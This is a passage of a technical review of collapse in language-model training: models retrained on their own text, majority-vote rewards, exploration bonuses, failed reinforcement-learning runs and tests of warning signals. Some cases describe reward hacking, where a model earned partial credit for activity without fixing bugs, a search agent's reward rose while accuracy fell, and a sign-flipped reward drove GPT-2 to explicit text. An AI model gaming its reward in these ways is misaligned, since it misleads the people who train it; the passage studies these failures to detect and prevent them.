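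The evidence does not fit the stronger version of either explanation. Removing the mismatch saved the VeXact runs, so it was not merely a symptom of bad updates. Nor was it constant background noise, since a lower learning rate suppressed it. Li and colleagues treat the numerical gap as approximately fixed during training and separate it from the part of the mismatch that changes with the trainer. That description doesn't fit the runs in *Beyond Precision*, where the gap grew even though each batch received only one update.

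A feedback loop could also explain the conflicting FP16 results. If the mismatch grows exponentially once the loop begins, a starting value 24 times smaller delays collapse by only the time the mismatch takes to double four or five times. A short enough FP16 run would then finish before collapsing, but a longer one would still collapse. No experiment has tested this explanation, and the mismatch may not grow exponentially.

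These results come from a narrow set of runs. Most models had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and the 30-billion-parameter model uses only about 3 billion for each token. The tasks were almost entirely mathematics with answers that a program can check, so the results may not carry over to learned reward models or to long tasks with tools. The VeXact comparison with GRPO covers three seeds, while Qi and colleagues and *Beyond Precision* do not report repeats with different seeds. Their results for corrections also conflict, since capping the weight on each token prevented collapse in *Beyond Precision* but only postponed it in the tests by Qi and colleagues.

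A more direct test would train the model from *Beyond Precision* well past step 300, with its original learning rate and exactly matched programs. If the run still collapsed, that would show that noisy gradients can cause collapse without any mismatch. The matched run in *Miles v0.1* used the same base model and similar problems, but the ordinary run it was compared with performed equally well and did not collapse, so the comparison could not test whether exact matching prevents collapse.

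## Controlled experiments on models trained repeatedly on their own output

In most of the mathematics runs described so far, a program checked each answer against a known solution. Other experiments remove that check. Some train a model on text that an earlier version of it generated, and others reward a model for repeating its most common answer. These models can collapse even if the generating program and the training program agree exactly.

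### Training on the previous model's text

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-2. This lowered the model's perplexity on such text from 115 to 34. They then split the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the fine-tuned model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and trained the next model on the continuations. Each generated dataset was as large as the original, and they ran the experiment with five random seeds.

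In one condition, the later models trained only on generated text. Another condition added a random 10% of the original data to the training set at every generation, and performance on real articles declined only slightly. For generated text alone, the paper gives the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise of 20 to 28 points or a rise from 20 to 28. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity in an earlier version of the paper rose, fell back somewhat and settled 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. A rise from 20 to 28, or 40%, fits that range, while a rise of 20 points from 34 does not.

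Shumailov and colleagues looked for lost rare content by scoring each generation's text with the first model. Over the generations, more of the text had low perplexity, so later models were producing more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, but a growing tail had very high perplexity. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about churches, the fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The scores are indirect evidence of lost rare content, since they do not identify which words or facts disappeared.

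The models generated the text with beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step. Beam search favours likely text, so it would narrow the data even if every model fitted its training set perfectly. A penalty on repeated phrases did not help. It pushed the models towards less likely continuations, and perplexity doubled.

Sampling without any such preference has a different effect. If a model trains on unaltered samples from its own distribution p, the average gradient at the first step is zero:

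average, over y sampled from p, of ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities always sum to 1. Each finite sample still changes the model, but the changes have no systematic direction. Sampling at a temperature T below 1 systematically favors likelier tokens, because it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. With T at 0.8, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 94% and 6%. If each new model matched this sampling distribution perfectly, the likelier token would reach 99.9% after five rounds.

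In *Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models*, Herel and Mikolov (2024) trained GPT-2 on its own output, one text at a time. They sampled up to 200 tokens at a temperature of 0.8, took one gradient step on them, and generated the next text with the updated weights. In the published example, the first text was a business essay. By update 50 the model was repeating a sentence about cannabis users, and by update 100 it was producing variations on one sentence about a "final release". The run ended in pure repetition at update 133.

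The loss on the model's own text fell almost to zero while the loss on Wikipedia articles rose. The repetition began sooner at higher learning rates. It also began sooner in larger models, in a comparison of GPT-2 models with 100 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The paper does not report how many runs each curve is based on, so the effect of size in particular needs confirmation.

### Replacing or keeping the earlier data

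In both experiments, new text replaced old text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with adding the new text to the old. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of children's stories. After each round, the model generated a new collection of the same size. The researchers either replaced the previous training set with this collection or combined the two, then trained a newly initialised model on the result.

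When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on held-out TinyStories text rose with each round, for every model size and at both sampling temperatures, 0.3 and 1.0. It rose faster at 0.3. By the eighth round, the 125-million-parameter model produced non-words such as "possibilitant" and "lovedk". When the new stories were added to the old ones instead, the error stayed level or fell.

Accumulation also gives each new model more data, which could explain the difference by itself. As a control, Gerstgrasser and colleagues generated entirely new collections that grew at the same pace, without the original stories. The error still rose, but more slowly, so both adding data and keeping the original stories helped.

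A simple linear model reproduces the pattern. Under replacement, the error grows without limit, as in the bell-curve calculation with an unknown mean, but it grows far more slowly if the datasets grow as in the control. With accumulation, the error added in round i shrinks as 1/i², and the total error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error.

This result has two limitations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated TinyStories, so even the "original" data were machine text with a small vocabulary. A stable average error also does not guarantee that the output stays varied. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the comparison with a model that generates pictures of faces, accumulating data greatly slowed the decline, but details such as glasses disappeared from the pictures.

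#### Fresh data

Old data can hold the error down, but they cannot tell a model anything new. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, calculate what fresh human data add, using a model that estimates how often each token follows a given context. Let α be the share of fresh human data in each round. If the rounds are large and equal in size, the average squared error settles at

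first model's error / (1 − (1 − α)²)

With 10% fresh data, the error settles at about 5.3 times the first model's, and with 50% at 1.33 times. If the datasets also grow without limit, any constant share of fresh data above zero brings the error down to zero. Shumailov and colleagues drew the 10% in their experiment from the same finite set of articles each time, rather than adding fresh data.

Bakshi and Chakraborty also consider a detector that filters out generated text. If it removes 90% of the generated text and, by mistake, 10% of the human text, the human share rises from 10% to 50%, but only 18% of the data remain. Their formulas give a final error of 7.4 times the first model's, which is worse than without the detector. Filtering helps here only if someone collects more data to replace what the detector removed.

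### The dispute over what counts as collapse

Whether the OPT-125M experiment shows collapse depends on the definition used, as with the disputed image-generation experiment, because the error rose and then levelled off. Schaeffer and colleagues add that Shumailov and colleagues called the result collapse because later models produced text that the original model would never have produced, not because it met their own definitions of early or late collapse.

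Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the experiment does not show a loss of rare content either. This is harder to accept, because a shift towards text to which the first model assigned high probability is what one would expect if rare content were disappearing, even though the scores do not prove it. Their point about the bell-curve recursion is stronger. The error there grows because the mean drifts, while the shrinking variance adds only a limited amount. A rising error and a loss of variety can therefore occur together without one causing the other.

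### Which features of language fade first

Perplexity and average error combine all features of a text into one number. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, counted 17 features separately. Liu had GPT-2 generate 3,000 texts of 256 tokens, trained it on them for one pass, and repeated the cycle with the updated model until there were eleven generations, counting the original. Before the runs, Liu gave each feature a depth from 0 to 3, based on how many nested grammatical relations it requires.

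| Feature | Depth | Change in GPT-2, first to last generation |
|---|---|---|
| Connectives such as "however" | 0 | +126% |
| Hedges such as "perhaps" | 0 | +44% |
| Exclamation marks | 0 | −99% |
| Regular past tense | 1 | +80% |
| Relative clauses | 2 | −28% |
| Passive voice | 2 | −56% |
| Question marks | 2 | −92% |
| Subjunctive | 3 | −53% |

Common measures of complexity rose over the same period. Words became longer, parse trees became deeper, and the share of distinct words in a 100-word window rose from 89% to 98%. Someone watching only these measures would have concluded that the writing was improving. The model's perplexity on its own text fell from 41 to 13. Liu penalised repeated words during generation, which may explain part of the rise in distinct words and why the loops that Herel and Mikolov saw did not appear.

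Liu repeated the experiment with four other models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. Across all five models, deeper features tended to fare worse, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.54. Depth explains about 29% of the variation in the rankings, while how common a feature was at the start explains about 5%. When GPT-2 trained on fresh human text for the same number of rounds, the relation with depth disappeared. This control is the best evidence that the pattern comes from self-training rather than from fine-tuning in general.

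The claim that deep features disappear is less well supported. In the largest model, the average change was −3% at depth 2 and +4% at depth 3, while depth-0 features more than quadrupled. In Pythia-1.4B, four of the six depth-2 features became more common. The correlation for GPT-2 is not statistically significant, and three shorter repeats gave weaker correlations. The prompts were all openings of declarative sentences, which favours essay-like prose and may have suppressed questions. The automatic detector also added noise, because it found only about 31% of passives.

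Liu presents the result as evidence against the theory that rare things disappear first, but the test is not decisive. In the calculation by Seddik and colleagues, the loss depends on how many examples each context has. Questions may be common in a corpus even though each particular question appears only once, so a feature's overall frequency is a poor guide to how likely it is to be lost through sampling.

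### How a majority vote can drive accuracy down to chance

Majority voting supplies a reward when nobody has the correct answers. The model answers a problem several times, and the training software treats the most frequent answer as correct and gives each matching response a reward of 1. The average reward is therefore highest when all responses agree, even if they are all wrong.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out the consequences for problems with two possible answers, + and −. If the policy answers + with probability p and gives three responses per update, the average push on the log-odds of + is

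F = p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

The push is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. A problem trained on its own therefore settles on whichever answer the model favoured at the start. If the initial favourite is right for 80% of the problems, the reward goes to 1 and accuracy to 80%. Getting from there to chance takes a second effect, which arises because all the problems share the network's parameters:

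1. At the start, the model favours + on half of the problems and − on the other half, each with a probability of 62%. Both groups push with a strength of 0.058 on any parameter that makes + more likely everywhere, in opposite directions, so the pushes cancel.
2. By chance, a few updates raise the log-odds of + by 0.1 on every problem. The + group now pushes with 0.067 and the − group with 0.047. The difference raises the log-odds of + further.
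3. As the general preference for + grows, the majority on one − problem after another switches to +. From then on, the vote rewards + on those problems as well.
4. The model answers + to everything. Every vote is unanimous and the reward is 1. If + is correct for half of the problems, accuracy is 50%.

The second step works only while the favoured answers have probabilities below about 79%. Above that, greater confidence weakens each problem's effect on the shared preference, and the preference dies out. Ordinary training on each problem moves its favoured answer towards that threshold, so the outcome depends on whether the shared preference grows faster. With N problems, the parameters specific to one problem get only 1/N of the training signal, while a shared parameter gets the signal from all of them. Adding problems therefore keeps each favoured answer below the threshold for longer,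 which gives the shared preference more time to grow.

Ding estimates the number of problems above which runs tend to collapse as

N ≈ 2.6 / ( λ² × log(F*/F₀) )

λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each answer, F₀ is the size of the push at the start, and F* is the largest possible push, 0.096. Ding took the constant 2.6 from simulations. With λ at 0.1 and the favoured answers at 62%, the formula gives about 506 problems, and the simulated runs changed from mostly stable to mostly collapsed at 536. Near that point the outcome depended on the random seed and was usually settled within the first 100 passes through the problems.

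#### A test on a small network

Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. Ding trained it briefly on correct labels, then on majority votes alone. Collapse was more frequent with more problems and with a higher sampling temperature, which made its answers less certain.

The decisive comparison used a network whose answer had to flip whenever the two halves of the input were swapped. This network cannot develop a preference for + on all inputs, and it never collapsed. When Ding added a parameter that favored + on every input, collapse returned, and nearly every run failed when the parameter's effect was strong enough. This intervention is much stronger evidence that the shared preference is a cause of collapse than the observation that large sets of problems fail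 more often.

To keep one answer from taking over, Ding added a bonus for keeping the pooled answers balanced between + and −. The network then gave both answers about equally often, but in a pattern unrelated to the sums, and accuracy still fell to chance.

For full-size language models, Ding relies on earlier studies. In one by He and colleagues, training was stable on up to 128 problems, but with 512 or more, reward consistently rose while accuracy fell. In another, by Shafayat and colleagues, some runs ended with the model giving the same answer to every problem.

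### When a bonus for rare answers prevents collapse

Hwang and Hwang (2026) study one problem at a time in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*. They ask how large an exploration bonus, an extra reward for uncommon answers, has to be. If a group contains G responses and k of them give a certain answer, each of those k earns

bonus = c × log(G/k)

where c sets the strength. The threshold follows from a group that is almost unanimous, with G − 1 matching responses and one exception. A matching response earns 1 + c × log(G/(G − 1)), and the exception earns c × log G. The exception comes out ahead when c × log(G − 1) exceeds 1. For groups of 8, c has to be above 0.514.

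GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, so the threshold depends on when the software adds the bonus. If the bonus is part of the reward before the division, the division scales both equally and the threshold stays the same. If the software adds the bonus afterwards, the division has already enlarged the gap in the majority reward from 1 to G/√(G − 1), which is about 3 for groups of 8. The bonus then has to be about three times as large to rescue a nearly collapsed policy, and somewhat less than that for a policy that still gives varied answers.

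| Smallest sufficient c | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus before the division | 0.514 | 0.369 | 0.291 | 0.241 |
| Bonus after it, varied answers (ten options) | 1.454 | 1.074 | 0.876 | 0.780 |
| Bonus after it, nearly collapsed | 1.554 | 1.526 | 1.674 | 1.946 |

Hwang and Hwang tested these values on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open-weight model. It answered 64 ten-option multiple-choice questions with a single letter each, so they could compute the exact probability of every answer. For each group size and each placement of the bonus, they trained with c at 0.8 and about 1.2 times the predicted threshold, using two seeds. When training started from varied answers, every run collapsed at the lower value and none collapsed at the higher.

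Most of the questions that collapsed settled on the same letter, although the theory treats each question separately. A general preference for one letter is the kind of shared direction that Ding describes. This preference emerged with only 64 questions, so the figure of 128 from earlier studies is not a safe limit for every task.

#### Free-form mathematics

A second test had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B write solutions to 128 problems from MATH-500, a standard mathematics problem set. The problems were chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. Training lasted 200 steps with groups of 8. A problem counted as collapsed once a single answer made up at least 95% of the samples that contained an answer.

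Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems that began undecided had collapsed by step 200. When the bonus was applied before the division with c at 0.6, at most 1.9% had collapsed. The same bonus applied after the division had almost no effect, with 62% to 77% collapsing. Further runs placed one threshold between 0.45 and 0.6 and the other between 1.2 and 1.8, consistent with the predictions. These percentages exclude problems on which many responses gave no final answer, and such responses became more common in some runs.

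| | Single sample correct | At least one of 32 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no bonus | 48.1% | 56.1% |
| Majority vote, bonus of 0.6 before the division | 36.5% | 71.0% |

Collapse raised accuracy on single samples from 35.4% in the untrained model to 48.1%. This is about what we would expect if the model always gave the answer it initially gave most often, since that answer was right half of the time. But collapse removed the chance of finding the correct answer elsewhere among the samples. Hwang and Hwang also had a separate scoring model choose the best of 32 solutions. It reached 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it, compared with 60.3% on samples from the untrained model.

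The bonus kept alternative answers available but did not identify the correct one. Hwang and Hwang prove that, for a single problem, a bonus that treats all answers alike does not change their ranking by probability. Correcting a wrong majority answer requires a signal that distinguishes between answers, such as a program that checks them.

### Outside information, speed and gradients

| Experiment | Remaining link to outside information | Course of the failure |
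|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, generated text only | human-written prompts, pretrained starting weights | error levels off; samples off topic by generation 5 |
| GPT-2, one text per update | none after pretraining | pure repetition at update 133 |
| TinyStories, data replaced | none after the first round | error keeps rising; non-words by round 8 |
| TinyStories, data accumulated | original stories in every training set | no rise in error |
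| Liu's five models | fixed prompts | gradual change over ten rounds of training |
| Majority vote, mathematics | problems without their answers | most undecided problems collapse within 200 steps |

In the OPT-125M experiment, every generation of the model continued blocks of real Wikipedia text, so human writing still influenced the output even in the condition without original training data. This may be one reason why the error levelled off there but kept rising for TinyStories, where each new model also started without pretraining. No experiment has varied the prompts alone, so this explanation is a guess.

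The speed of collapse depends heavily on how often the model's output feeds back into its weights. In Herel and Mikolov's run, GPT-2 fell into repetition after training on 133 of its own texts, while Liu's models trained on 30,000 and still wrote grammatical sentences. Herel and Mikolov updated the weights before generating each new text, whereas Liu generated 3,000 texts from fixed weights. The two experiments can't be compared cleanly because they also differed in prompts and in the penalty on repetition. In general, a count of generations is hard to interpret without the amount of text and the number of updates in each.

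None of these studies attributes collapse to large gradients. Shumailov and colleagues expected small ones, because generated text usually produces very small gradients in a model close to the one that generated it. As GPT-2's loss on its own text approached zero, its gradients must have shrunk as well, because a nearly certain token contributes almost no gradient. Gradients also vanish when a model is trained on its own majority vote. Under GRPO, a unanimous group contributes nothing to the gradient, so the training signal disappears just when the model has stopped giving other answers. The collapse then lasts, and a monitor triggered by a spike in the gradient norm would miss it.

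This does not rule out earlier spikes. Herel and Mikolov rescaled gradients with a norm above 1, as did Liu, which would have limited the effect of a spike, and neither paper reports the norms. Hwang and Hwang saw unstable steps in a small test network, but only with an exploration coefficient of 10 or more, far above what was needed to prevent collapse.

### How far the results carry over to practice

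Schaeffer and colleagues consider full replacement of the training data unrealistic for large models trained on web text. Developers instead add new data to old, filter the result and use more of it each time. Under these conditions, they expect the average error to stay under control and some rare content to be lost, though they cannot say how much. Schaeffer was also one of the lead researchers on the TinyStories study, which supplies much of the evidence for the prediction about average error.

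They also estimate that trillions of models could be trained in succession before a corpus the size of the public web collapsed completely, losing all variety. The estimate treats the web as one large frequency table and is of little use for contexts with only a few examples, which lose variety much sooner.

Some of these experiments resemble fine-tuning more than pretraining. Schaeffer and colleagues object that developers do not build each leading model by continuing from its predecessor's weights. A reinforcement learning run, however, does continue from the same weights, and the model learns from its own text at every step. Herel and Mikolov's training loop has the same structure but no reward. Majority voting is closer still to fine-tuning in practice, because researchers already use it to train language models on problems that come without answers.

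The largest gap in this evidence is model size. The biggest model in the experiments on generated text had 2.8 billion parameters, and the free-form majority-vote runs used 1.5 billion, far fewer than leading commercial models have. Greater size did not obviously protect the models tested. The larger versions of GPT-2 fell into repetition sooner, and Liu found the strongest relation with depth in the largest model. Developers also cannot yet use Ding's formula to determine how many problems are safe. Predictions based on the small Transformer's initial state matched the outcome in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, and most of the errors were runs that collapsed after being predicted to stay stable.

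## Case reports of failed runs and their outputs

The most useful case reports of failed runs include the text the model was writing when it failed. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to call software tools and printed an example from each stage of the breakdown. Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) recounts failed runs on software repair and on answering questions with a search tool. *LongCat-Next* describes garbled text in runs on questions about images.

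Some of the failed outputs consist mostly of control tokens, which are reserved markers that the surrounding software uses to detect where a tool call or the model's turn begins and ends.

| Output | Chart pattern | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Stray control tokens inside ordinary replies | share of malformed replies grows | Hao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
| A tool-call marker and an end marker with nothing between them | reward drops suddenly, KL divergence spikes and stays high | the same run, later |
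| Replies of about four tokens | entropy falls from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps | Verma, software repair, first version |
| Near-identical searches and answers | entropy slides over 250 steps, reward can look flat | Verma, search agent, first version |
| Incoherent, almost random text | entropy explodes | Verma, search agent with an entropy bonus |
| Garbled tokens | entropy, gradient norm and training-inference mismatch rise together, then reward falls | *LongCat-Next* |
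| Loops or nonsense | reward flat or rising, KL rising, a separate judge's score falling | Verma's failure catalogue, no run named |
| Long transcripts of edits and tests that fix nothing | entropy declines slowly, reward stays flat | Verma, software repair, sixth version |
| Switches of language | – | Manning's textbook list of symptoms |

### Tool calls that shrink to two markers

Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on 300 problems from BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model must call several tools to meet a user's requests. Each attempt could last up to 30 turns. It earned a reward of 1 if the simulated system ended in the right state and the calls matched the reference solution, and 0 otherwise.

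Early in the Qwen2.5 run, the model kept tool calls and ordinary replies separate. Then fragments of one began to appear in the other, a stage Hao and colleagues call "pollution". In the paper's example, a reply begins "The result is", followed by a tool-call marker and then an end-of-turn marker where the tool's name and arguments should be. In the last stage, most replies consisted only of a tool-call marker followed by an end-of-turn marker. The share of held-out BFCL-V3 problems the model solved fell from 3.5% before training to zero at the end. For Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 12.5% to 1.5%.

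The researchers then tested the Qwen2.5 models on ACEBench, a second benchmark with unfamiliar tools. They ran it once in the tool-call format from training and once in ACEBench's own format.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, average score | BFCL-V3 | ACEBench, training format | ACEBench, its own format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| GRPO alone | 0 | 0 | 24.75 |
| Supervised training alone | 16.75 | 24.1 | 0 |
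| GRPO interleaved with supervised training | 20.0 | 21.6 | 8.75 |
| The same, with written reflections | 25.75 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

The collapsed model scored zero in the format it had trained on but did almost as well as the original model in the other format. Hao and colleagues conclude that the collapse hid the model's ability to use tools rather than destroying it. The evidence for this is good for single tool calls but missing for longer tasks, because even the original model scored zero on the multi-turn problems in ACEBench's own format. The surviving skill also predates the run, since GRPO alone had not taught the model anything that showed up in its final scores.

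They attribute the collapse to reinforcement learning amplifying the control tokens too much. The counts show that those tokens took over, but not why they increased, since an empty tool call received the same zero reward as any other failed attempt. The run had little chance of recovering because groups of identical empty calls gave GRPO no training signal and the KL penalty coefficient was only 0.0001.

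#### Supervised training between the stages

The remedy alternated reinforcement learning with supervised training on correct solutions. For Qwen2.5, the reinforcement learning stages lasted 50, 100 and 150 steps. When all attempts at a problem failed, its reference solution went into the next supervised training set. A second version added written reflections by GPT-5-mini on what had gone wrong in the model's attempts.

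Both versions prevented the collapse and raised the BFCL-V3 score well above its starting point. But the interleaved models lost more than half of the original score when tested in ACEBench's own format, and the model trained only on correct solutions scored zero there. A developer who tested only in the training format would have seen a much smaller loss.

Providing correct solutions did not always help. When Hao and colleagues included one reference solution among every eight attempts during GRPO, the Qwen2.5 model ended at 1.5% on BFCL-V3. Giving hints during some attempts left it at zero. Supervised training before GRPO worked for Qwen2.5, which reached 17.25%, but Qwen3-1.7B did well for a while and then collapsed to zero. Hao and colleagues attribute the collapse to a difference in format, because the reinforcement learning prompts contained an empty reasoning section that the supervised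 examples lacked.

All of these scores come from the last checkpoint, so a run that peaked early and then failed gets the failing score. The methods are therefore ranked by their final performance, which can differ from their best performance during training.

### Four-token replies in software repair

Verma's harder task came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from GitHub projects. A 14-billion-parameter model issued shell commands in a sealed sandbox, and its attempt earned a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed. The first run used about 280 bugs and plain GRPO, with no KL penalty and nothing to keep entropy up. Within 30 steps, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and the replies shrank to about four tokens, too few to fix a bug. The job kept running and the loss kept changing, so nothing alerted the operator that the model had stopped working.

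A group in which every attempt fails contributes no gradient, and this run's objective had no other term. The parameters can therefore only have moved because of the few groups with at least one success, as Verma partly acknowledges. If this is right, a handful of lucky attempts drove the collapse. Verma describes the model as retreating to a short, safe output on a task it could hardly ever solve, but this explanation is incomplete. Short replies earned nothing either, so safety does not explain why the updates favoured them.

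Five more versions followed:

| Version | Changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | KL penalty, and a limit on updates to the tokens that most reduce entropy | run survives, entropy oscillates |
| 3 | stronger settings for both, new learning rate | entropy stable, reward declines |
| 4 | new way of averaging the loss, partial credit for intermediate steps | first stable reward, early overfitting |
| 5 | constant learning rate, up to 300 bugs | collapse |
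| 6 | lower and decaying learning rate, stronger update limit, KL coefficient of 0.01, at most ten turns | stable to step 146, no new bugs solved |

Most versions changed several things at once, although Verma presents this as a lesson in changing one thing at a time. The sixth changed five settings, so its stability can't be credited to the learning rate or any other single change. The accounts of the fifth version also conflict. One chapter says it collapsed at steps 18 to 22, but the failure catalogue lists it as an example of runs that stay stable for about 80 steps and then collapse. The timing matters because a decaying learning rate would have had little time to act by step 20.

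In the sixth run, the model produced longer output, ran more commands and made more edits, all of which earned partial credit, but it did not repair more bugs. The average reward was 0.181, slightly below the 0.196 at step 16, and only about 5% of attempts passed any test. The run looked healthy by the usual standards, since its replies were full length and entropy was still 0.296 when Verma stopped it.

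This last case falls outside the definition of collapse, because the model failed to gain an ability rather than losing one it had. It does show why the partial credit needs checking against the tests. The extra points gave GRPO differences to learn from in groups where every repair failed, but those differences measured activity rather than progress toward passing the tests.

### Search agents that narrowed or dissolved

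Entropy fell more slowly, from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, in Verma's first search agent, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that looked up information over several turns before answering. The model kept repeating the same phrasings and search queries, so the attempts in a group became more alike and earned similar rewards. Learning stalled, though the reward curve could be mistaken for a plateau.

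The second and third versions added a bonus to the model's reward for high entropy. Entropy still collapsed when the bonus was small. When it was large, the model could increase its reward by spreading its probability over many tokens, and the text became incoherent. Verma concludes that no constant bonus can work, because the pressure towards narrow output varies during training. Two versions of one agent are weak evidence for such a general rule. Hwang and Hwang found constant bonuses that prevented collapse, although they rewarded uncommon answers instead of uncertain tokens.

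In the fourth version, Verma raised the upper limit of PPO's clip, which lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise further. Entropy still collapsed, but later. The fifth version added the update limit also used in the second software-repair run, and its entropy rose and fell in progressively smaller swings. Verma first recorded an equilibrium at 0.73, then corrected this when data up to step 750 showed a slow decline towards 0.64. Between steps 500 and 750, accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 5.6 on another, while entropy fell.

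There is no sign of a common safe level of entropy in these numbers. The first search agent began at 0.188, lower than the sixth software-repair run was when that run stopped. The runs differ in task, model and reply length, all of which affect how uncertain a model is about its next token.

Another search run failed because of its reward, which rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma argues that the problem would have been visible in logs of individual attempts, where one can see when a model searches without using what it finds. The failure catalogue describes a related fault in which the model recites retrieved passages. This happens when the training software fails to exclude the tool's output from the loss, so the model learns to predict the search results as if it had written them.

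### Exploding gradients in larger runs

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) published the reward and gradient curves of four failed runs that trained Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems with tools over several turns. Each step used 1,024 responses, 16 for each of 64 prompts, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Some runs made one update per batch and others made four. After a period of stable learning, the gradient norm exploded and the model collapsed.

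The usual fixes did not help. The runs with one update per batch are the most informative, because policy lag can't explain their failure. Liu and colleagues therefore suspected the gap between the generating program and the training program rather than the algorithm. They reached this explanation by elimination, so it could be wrong if they overlooked an alternative. Three months later, three of the same researchers co-wrote the blog version of *Beyond Precision*, which treats that gap as partly a product of the optimisation. The curves of the four runs fit either account. The maintained version of the earlier post limits its claims to the runs that support them and corrects some of its readings of the charts.

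#### One bad token

*LongCat-Next* describes in more detail how such a breakdown might start. It attributes the problem to a few tokens whose probabilities differed greatly between the two programs, while the other tokens in the same response differed by only about 0.001. Everything the model wrote after such a token depended on it, so one error could spoil the rest of the response.

A response containing a bad token can still receive a positive advantage, so training can make that token more likely. Later batches then contain more garbled text, and entropy rises.

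The developers first tried two methods that reweight or discard data according to importance ratios, but both delayed the rise in entropy by only a few steps. Some methods that judge a whole response by its average also failed, because an average can hide a large mismatch on a single token. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token response has a probability of 0.4 in the generating program and 0.01 in the training program. If all the other tokens match, the geometric mean of the ratios is 0.996, close enough to 1 to look harmless.

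They therefore discarded any response containing a token whose probabilities differed by more than a set threshold. A second filter removed responses with unusually high entropy for their batch. With both filters, the reward rose steadily and scores improved on most of the image benchmarks. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, the score rose from 49.3 to 53.5.

The success of the filters is stronger evidence than the matching curves that bad tokens help cause the failure. But the two filters were used together, and the entropy filter would remove garbled text whatever had produced it, so the result doesn't show how many of the breakdowns began with a single token.

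### A reversed reward

A fine-tuned model can also fail without losing fluency. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue texts in ways that human raters liked. In one run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. Training still favoured natural language, so the model learned to write fluent text that raters would score lowest. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, and the model soon wrote almost only this kind of text. The researchers noticed the problem only after the run had finished.

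A check for repetition or garbled tokens would probably have missed the problem in these outputs, but reading a few of them would have revealed it. The incident also shows that a penalty for diverging from the base model can preserve the form of the text while the reward makes its content worse.

### Single runs and selective reporting

A single run can refute a general rule. For example, Liu and colleagues had runs fail with one update per batch, which shows that training on fresh data does not guarantee stability. Estimating how often runs fail requires knowing how many were attempted, since four collapses would be a failure rate of 100% in four attempts but 1% in four hundred.

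Verma complains that papers report the small fraction of runs that worked and leave out the failures. A book about failures has the opposite bias, because it leaves out runs that were too uneventful to write about.

Single runs are also weak evidence for remedies. If a setup collapses in half of its runs by chance, then after a change that does nothing, the next run will still avoid collapse half of the time. An engineer who keeps changing settings until a run succeeds will always end with an apparent cure. Repeating the old and new settings with several random seeds would distinguish a real improvement from luck, but a run on a 14-billion-parameter model is expensive, and developers under pressure to finish tend to move on once something works.

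The charts give limited evidence about the order of events. For the search agents, Verma plotted the logged values of entropy and filled in the shape of the curve between them. A reader can trust the start and end of such a curve, but not a claim that entropy changed direction a few steps before the reward did. Studying that order requires logs and text samples from every step.

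## Tests of warning signals

A change in entropy or gradient norm is a useful warning only if it comes early enough to act on and seldom occurs in runs that turn out well. Case reports rarely establish either point. Verma claims that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps in advance. The signs are falling entropy, a shrinking spread of rewards, spikes in KL divergence or gradient norm, and more outputs that the software cannot parse. The claim is based on runs that failed, so it doesn't show how many healthy runs would have the same signs.

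A signal can also detect nearly every failure but come too late to warn of it. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested whether probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations at each token, could warn that a single response was about to degenerate into a loop. On Apertus and Llama models, the probes raised an alarm before most loops began. On Mistral, they flagged 99% of the looping responses, but mostly after the loop had started.

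Some training signals are late in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) tracks how closely gradients align in runs where the generator uses outdated weights. At a learning rate just high enough to cause collapse, alignment stayed near the level of a stable run, then rose sharply around the time of collapse. Alignment can also spike early in stable runs, while the reward is climbing.

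### A three-part rule for agents

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) tested a warning rule on runs not used to set its thresholds. The main runs trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, with at most 50 steps per episode. The agent received a reward of 10 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. At each step it also predicted its next observation, and it received a small extra reward if the prediction scored better than the previous one. These extra rewards could change an episode's total by at most 0.1.

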